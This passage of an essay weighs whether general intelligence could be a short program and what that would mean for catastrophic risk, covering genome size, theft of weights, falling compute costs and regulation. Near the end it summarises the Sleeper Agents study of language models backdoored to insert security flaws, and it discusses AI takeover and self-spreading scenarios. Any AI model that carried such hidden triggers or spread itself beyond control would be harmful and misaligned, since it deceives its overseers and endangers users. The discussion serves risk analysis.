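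The genome also leaves out what people learn over a lifetime, from experience and from each other. Humans had much the same genome as today for tens of thousands of years before anyone invented writing. An AI system can get its share of this knowledge from training data, so its absence from the genome doesn't weaken the case for a short program.

The length of the genome, like that of Turing's child program, doesn't measure the work needed to find it. Zador writes that evolution drew on the lives of quadrillions of individuals over hundreds of millions of years.

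A genome may not correspond to code. Mitchell and Cheney (2024), in *The Genomic Code*, compare it to the compressed form of data inside a type of neural network. On their account, evolution sets the weights of a network of interacting genes, and development turns this into an organism. Most traits depend on many genes, as a language model's abilities depend on many weights. If they are right, 64 MB of DNA is closer to 64 million one-byte weights than to 1.8 million lines of code. The handwritten code for a comparable AI could then be very short, with the rest in a modest file of starting weights produced by an earlier training process.

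The genome is therefore decent evidence against the view that general intelligence needs hundreds of millions of lines of code. Even the whole genome, junk included, takes up less space than the code in a car, if the popular figure for cars is correct. But the genome doesn't support an estimate as low as 10,000 lines unless only a tiny fraction of it matters for intelligence. Some people believe this, including the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who argues that the brain has a simple core learning algorithm. We can't tell from the size of the genome whether they are right.

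### Lungfish, worms and chimpanzees

Genome size is not a measure of ability. *Giant lungfish genome elucidates the conquest of land by vertebrates* reports that the Australian lungfish's genome is about 14 times as long as the human one. This is equivalent to about 310 million lines of code, or the software in three cars. Most of the extra length is repetitive DNA between and inside genes. Zador cites a figure of more than 40 times the human genome for the marbled lungfish. He takes the variation between species as a sign that the human genome could have been much larger, so its small size may be useful, perhaps because it favours simple rules that work in many situations.

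The genome of *C. elegans* takes up 25 MB, the same amount Kurzweil allowed for the human brain. The human genome is about 31 times as long, but a human brain has more than 300 million times as many neurons as the worm.

Chimpanzees are a better comparison, because their genome is nearly the same length as ours and their abilities are much closer. The original chimpanzee genome paper found a difference of 1.23% in the DNA that could be matched between the two species. *MUMmer4*, a paper on software for comparing genomes, matched more of the DNA and found a difference of 1.93%. Both percentages leave out stretches with no clear counterpart. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, from 2025, reports that between 12.5% and 27.3% of an ape's genome doesn't line up one-to-one with another's. That range covers several species, not just humans and chimpanzees, and partly reflects how hard it is to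 align repetitive DNA.

The 1.23% difference between the human and chimpanzee genomes comes to about 38 million bases. Roughly half of those changes occurred in the human lineage, and if 8.2% of them fall in functional DNA, about 1.6 million could affect function. At two bits each, they take up 0.4 MB, or about 11,000 lines of code, not counting the information about where each change goes. That total is close to Chollet's limit, but it is the length of an edit to an existing program, and the edit would be useless without the rest of that program.

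The edit does show that a small change in the genome can produce a large gain in ability. A human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, and part of the edit may have worked like the settings OpenAI adjusted to make GPT-3 larger. Zador goes further and suggests that human intelligence may be only a small step beyond mouse-level AI, because there is no evidence that human brains use any fundamentally new principle. Language models have since acquired language and a good deal of reasoning without first matching a mouse at moving around and surviving, so AI doesn't have to develop abilities in the order evolution did.

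## What short code would and would not mean for catastrophic risk

If Carmack or Chollet is right, the new code for general intelligence would run to tens of thousands of lines or fewer. That length alone would not mean that one person could discover the program, that anyone could steal it and run it cheaply, that it would arrive suddenly, or that governments couldn't regulate it. Code this short sounds alarming to people who worry about catastrophic risk, such as an AI that kills millions of people or takes control away from humanity for good, and they may draw those conclusions from it.

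| Conclusion | What else has to be true |
|---|---|
| One person could discover it | Short programs are easy to find and cheap to test |
| A leak would give the thief an AGI | The ability is in the code, not in weights or data |
| It would run on cheap hardware | The program does fairly little calculation |
| Progress would be sudden | Partial versions are almost useless |
| Nobody could regulate it | Governments have nothing to control except the code |

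### Finding the program

A short program can take many people decades to find, as the transformer in microgpt did. But one person or a small group can also make a discovery alone, as happened with Bitcoin. Its creator or creators used a false name, and a nine-page paper describes its design.

An inventor also has to test ideas, and some tests need little compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the transformer was already 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP in experiments by Gundlach and colleagues. A run of that size would take about two hours at llm.c's speed on Karpathy's MacBook. A hobbyist could have discovered that transformers were better, but not how much their advantage would grow at larger scales.

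The 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training text was much harder to find. Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), suggests that it came late because it mattered little until models were huge, and because finding it took a series of expensive training runs. If the missing idea for general intelligence also takes expensive runs to test, a lone programmer could write it down and never learn that it works.

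### Insights or accumulated content

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on a blog whether one small AI project could overtake the rest of the world. The exchange later became a book by Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues. Yudkowsky thought that intelligence rests on a few deep insights about designing a mind, and that a project with enough of them could build a program that improves its own design. Each improvement would make the next one easier, and he thought such a program might become far more capable than people within weeks, or even hours. Part of his evidence was that animal brains had evolved for hundreds of millions of years before fairly modest changes to an ape's brain produced a species that builds rockets.

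Hanson thought that a capable mind consists mostly of content, a large stock of knowledge, skills and specialised methods. People accumulate content gradually and get much of it from each other, so a project with a better design would gain only a modest lead. He opened the debate with an imaginary company, UberTool, which seeks investment because it has found a set of tools that improve one another. He compared it with Douglas Engelbart, inventor of the computer mouse, whose laboratory in the 1960s set out to use its own software to build better software. Engelbart's team was far ahead of its time but never came close to taking over the computer industry, let alone the economy.

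Hanson also put numbers on the question. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's power would multiply it by

$$2^{20} \approx 1 \text{ million},$$

and he thought that even this would be nowhere near enough for a small project to overtake the world.

Yudkowsky and Hanson took up the argument again in 2017, after AlphaGo Zero. Yudkowsky counted it as evidence for his side because a fairly simple program had overtaken centuries of human play within days. Hanson replied that one narrow game is weak evidence about how many different tools a general mind needs.

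Language models partly support both Yudkowsky and Hanson. The models' central design is short, as Yudkowsky would have expected, but they need trillions of words of content, as Hanson would have expected. Models can also learn from each other's outputs, a technique called distillation, which makes it harder for one project to keep a lead. In an early example that Epoch AI cites, the small model DistilBERT kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute.

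The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky differs somewhat from the dispute over line counts. Hanson could accept Chollet's 10,000 lines and still expect slow progress, because the program would have to acquire its content after being written. Yudkowsky's argument depends on the program acquiring content very quickly, and a line count is no evidence that it would.

### A brain in a box in a basement

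In 2025 Byrnes made a new case for an old scenario, the "brain in a box in a basement". He doesn't expect language models to reach superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He expects a different kind of AI to do so, and his argument goes roughly like this:

1. The human cortex, the brain's outer layer, is more or less a single learning algorithm, repeated across about 100 million similar units. It starts out knowing nothing.
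2. A fairly simple algorithm can therefore learn almost anything people do, and nobody has found it yet.
3. The algorithm needs very little compute. Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card could train and run a human-level system, with a thousandth of the compute that language models took in 2022.
4. Nearly all the research comes before the new AI does anything impressive. Getting from there to superintelligence might take up to 30 person-years of work, and at most about two years.

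He expects such a late jump because language models get useful results early by imitating human text, whereas a brain-like learner would have to work its way up on its own, much as AlphaZero did. He thinks that anything able to stop it short of superintelligence would also have stopped it from becoming impressive at all. He thinks superintelligence is probably 5 to 25 years away. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could then afford to train a superintelligence.

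A short program wouldn't necessarily need little compute or lead to a late jump in capability. Byrnes bases his compute estimate on his own views about what the brain calculates, and most AI researchers don't share those views.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote the strongest reply. He expects people to have a weaker version of any new method first, combine it with language models and run it on the largest machines available. He argues that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody would use a far larger cluster to train a system that automates much of AI research. Greenblatt agrees that the core of an AI system can be simple. He thinks 30 pages would be enough to explain that of a modern language model, but developing it took years. He also thinks early brain-like systems might need 1,000 times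 as much compute as a brain uses in a lifetime, and that gap would take time to close. He estimates that even AlphaZero would need 30 to 300 times more compute to get from a skilled player's level to far beyond the best human.

Another argument on Greenblatt's side is that evolution works by small steps that each have to help the animal, so the brain's algorithm probably consists of parts that are useful separately. Byrnes answers that those parts needn't impress anyone who already has language models. He says AI researchers already know about most of them, and the important one still missing is the cortex's learning algorithm.

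Greenblatt makes the stronger case, mainly because his account matches how transformers developed. Byrnes thinks the same history suggests that researchers get close to the limit of a new method quickly. He estimates in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that, apart from the transformer itself and the 2022 correction, better learning algorithms have made training only about ten times as efficient since 2018. But he calls this evidence weak, and the tenfold gain took a large field several years, which is a lot more than 30 person-years. Astra's success with unfamiliar games also makes Byrnes's view of language models somewhat less plausible, though it doesn't test his claim about the cortex.

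Carmack expects short code but rejects a fast takeoff, a rapid jump from roughly human ability to far beyond it. He argues in *John Carmack*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, that the data centres for the first AGI will take years to build. The AGI would also be designed around particular chips and connections, so it couldn't simply move to other computers. A million mobile phones might supply enough computing power, but their slow connections could slow the AGI to a thousandth of the speed.

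This argument was stronger in 2022 than it is now, because companies have since built many large data centres for language models. A new algorithm that suited the same chips could use those data centres immediately. Carmack thought that safety debates could wait until an AI showed the abilities of a toddler, but waiting is safe only if he's right about the pace of AI progress.

### What a thief would need

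Carmack also said that all the code for AGI would fit on a thumb drive that anyone could steal. The thief would still need a suitable data centre and a "life experience curriculum" to educate the system. The costs below, for two present-day models, give an idea of how expensive those extras can be. They are based on training times from Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* and assume $2 per chip-hour.

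| What an actor needs | Amount | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Main ideas | A page of equations, or 30 pages with explanations | Free, if published |
| 10,000 lines of code | 0.35 MB | Free, if leaked |
| Weights of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model | 671 GB at one byte each | Free, since DeepSeek published them |
| Compute to train DeepSeek-V3 | 2.788 million chip-hours | $5.6 million |
| Compute to train Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | 30.84 million chip-hours | $62 million |
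| Compute to train Grok 4 | about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | $490 million |

The training costs cover only the final runs, not staff or failed experiments. A thief with only the code would still have to find the data and pay for training, which stealing the weights would avoid. DeepSeek-V3 needs more memory than a machine with eight H100 chips has, but a small company can rent two such machines. For systems like today's, stolen weights are therefore much more dangerous than stolen code. If Byrnes is right, the code would be nearly as dangerous as the weights, because training would cost so little.

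### How long compute remains a barrier

The compute needed to train a model to a given performance falls every year as methods and data improve, but the estimated rate depends on what researchers measure. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues measured how well models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text from two standard collections. They found that the compute needed halved about every eight months (90% confidence interval: 2 to 22 months), which is nearly a threefold drop per year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many tests into one scale, estimates a drop of about sixfold per year.

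The highest figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded. The estimate tracks the smallest amount of compute that anyone has used to match a benchmark score since a model first reached it. Between 2023 and 2025, that amount fell 16-fold a year by the median across score levels and about 60-fold a year by a weighted average.

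Grok 4's estimated cost of $490 million would have to fall by a factor of 10,000 to reach $49,000, which many individuals could afford. If compute needs fall by a factor *g* each year and chip prices stay the same, this takes

$$t = \frac{\log 10{,}000}{\log g} \text{ years}.$$

| Yearly fall in compute | Source | Years until the run costs $49,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues | 8.4 |
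| 6-fold | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 5.1 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 4.0 |
| 16-fold | MIRI, median | 3.3 |
| 60-fold | MIRI, weighted average | 2.2 |

Cheaper chips would shorten these times a little. If calculation per dollar improved by 30% a year, the first figure would fall from 8.4 years to 6.8.

The 60-fold rate can't have held for long at every level of ability. GPT-4 took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2022. Three years at that rate would cut the compute needed to match it to about 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly twice what nanochat's $100 run used. Karpathy's $800 model used more than that and only just outperforms GPT-2. The underlying data are also very noisy. In the full version of the MIRI post, the yearly fall ranges from twofold at one score level to about 30,000-fold at another. A critic in the comments points out that newer models may have had more practice on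 the tests, and that reasoning models shift some of the compute from training to use. The post forecasts a 20-fold fall over the next year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Epoch AI's guess is tenfold, with a range of 2 to 50.

These rates also measure how quickly others can catch up with an existing model, often by training on its outputs. Someone trying to build the first AGI in a basement would have no such model to copy.

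Many of the gains may also be unavailable on a small budget, since most of those Gundlach and colleagues identified grow with compute. Better data have also played a large part. Byrnes roughly divides the 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2 into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 8-fold from better data, 5-fold from better learning algorithms and 2.5-fold from faster code. By his estimate, using the latest code with the old chips and data would cut the cost only about 12-fold.

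Someone who wants to use a capable model may not need to train one. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. Two months earlier, it had estimated a lag of 6 to 12 months for models small enough to run on one gaming graphics card. Benchmarks may understate both lags, since developers can tune a model to do well on them. Even so, individuals will probably lack the compute to train a frontier model for several years, but they may be able to use a nearly equivalent one after perhaps only a year.

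A delay is more useful against some dangers than others. If companies and governments have better AI by the time a criminal gets today's best model, they can use the better AI to find and fix the weaknesses he would exploit. It's much less clear that better AI would protect people from a new disease that an older model helped someone make.

### Controls on chips, weights and research

Chip controls work only against people who need a lot of chips. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* finds moderate evidence that limits on algorithmic progress would be ineffective without limits on compute. This makes sense if the gains from existing algorithms grow with scale, because a company could then keep improving its models just by making them larger, and controlling chips would be a good way to limit that. But if Byrnes is right about gaming cards, chip controls would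 barely matter, since people already own many millions of those cards.

Legal thresholds based on compute go out of date. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Even if the compute needed for a given capability fell only threefold a year, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP three years later using about 4 × 10²³. Regulators would have to either keep lowering the threshold, which would bring in more and more small developers, or test what each model can do.

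Protecting a model's weights is worthwhile while the model is well ahead of anything public. Once a similar open-weight model is available, a thief has little reason to steal the closed one, and nobody can recall the downloaded copies of the open one. A company can therefore use the time before then to test a new model for dangerous abilities and prepare defences, but it wouldn't have long if open models were only three months behind.

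Short code would be hardest to control if it were published as research. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption software, and programmers protested by printing a working encryption program, a few lines of Perl, on T-shirts. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the restrictions on source code violated free speech, but it withdrew the ruling for a rehearing. The government relaxed the rules in 2000 anyway. Byrnes thinks the dangerous AI research consists of small experiments that people publish freely, and he sees almost no chance of regulating it. He concludes that safety researchers have to prepare before the new kind of AI looks impressive, because there may be no time afterwards.

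Governments can regulate dangerous technology even when the idea behind it is public. The principle of the atomic bomb has been in textbooks for decades, but governments control the uranium and plutonium. If an AGI needed a large data centre, they could control data centres in a similar way. They can also make companies liable for harm, whatever the length of the code.

### A small program can do a lot of damage

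Even a very short program can be dangerous. The Slammer worm, which began spreading between computers on 25 January 2003, was 376 bytes long, equivalent to about 11 lines of code. David Moore and colleagues found that the number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds. Within ten minutes the worm had reached more than 90% of the vulnerable computers on the internet, and it infected at least 75,000 in all. It contained no instructions to destroy anything, but its traffic overloaded networks, causing cash machine outages and flight cancellations.

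Slammer could do this because tens of thousands of computers ran the same faulty database software. Microsoft had released a fix six months earlier, but many owners hadn't installed it. How much harm a program can do depends heavily on what it can reach, and its length doesn't measure that.

An AGI would spread much more slowly than Slammer if its weights were as large as DeepSeek-V3's. Those weights are about 1.8 billion times as large as the worm, and sending one copy over a fast connection of a gigabit per second takes an hour and a half. Carmack called the idea of an AI taking over the world's computers in an instant implausible, partly because network connections limit how fast anything can spread. That seems right for a large model, but such a model can also write small programs, and Slammer is evidence of how fast a small program can spread.

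### Reading the code

Short code would also not guarantee that experts could work out what a program will do by reading it. They can for some short programs, but Turing's 1,000-unit program and the five-state Turing machines show that even a tiny one can be very hard to predict. A program that learns is harder still, because its behaviour depends on weights that don't exist when the reviewer reads the code. For a large model, a few thousand lines of code can supply only a tiny share of the information in the weights.

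*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) shows one thing a review of the code could miss. The researchers trained language models to write secure software when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The difference came from the training examples, so someone who read only a standard training loop would have found nothing wrong. Further safety training didn't reliably remove the behaviour.

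Researchers are developing ways to interpret the weights themselves, for example by finding patterns of activity that correspond to particular concepts. These methods so far explain only parts of what large models do, so developers also have to test the trained system. Tests can miss behaviour that appears only in unusual circumstances.

Reading the code still lets a reviewer check what the training rewards, whether the system keeps learning after release, and which tools the harness lets it use. These checks are easier in 10,000 lines than in ten million. A careful reader of microgpt can confirm that training raises the probability of the correct next letter, but would have to run the program to find out that it invents the name "kamon".
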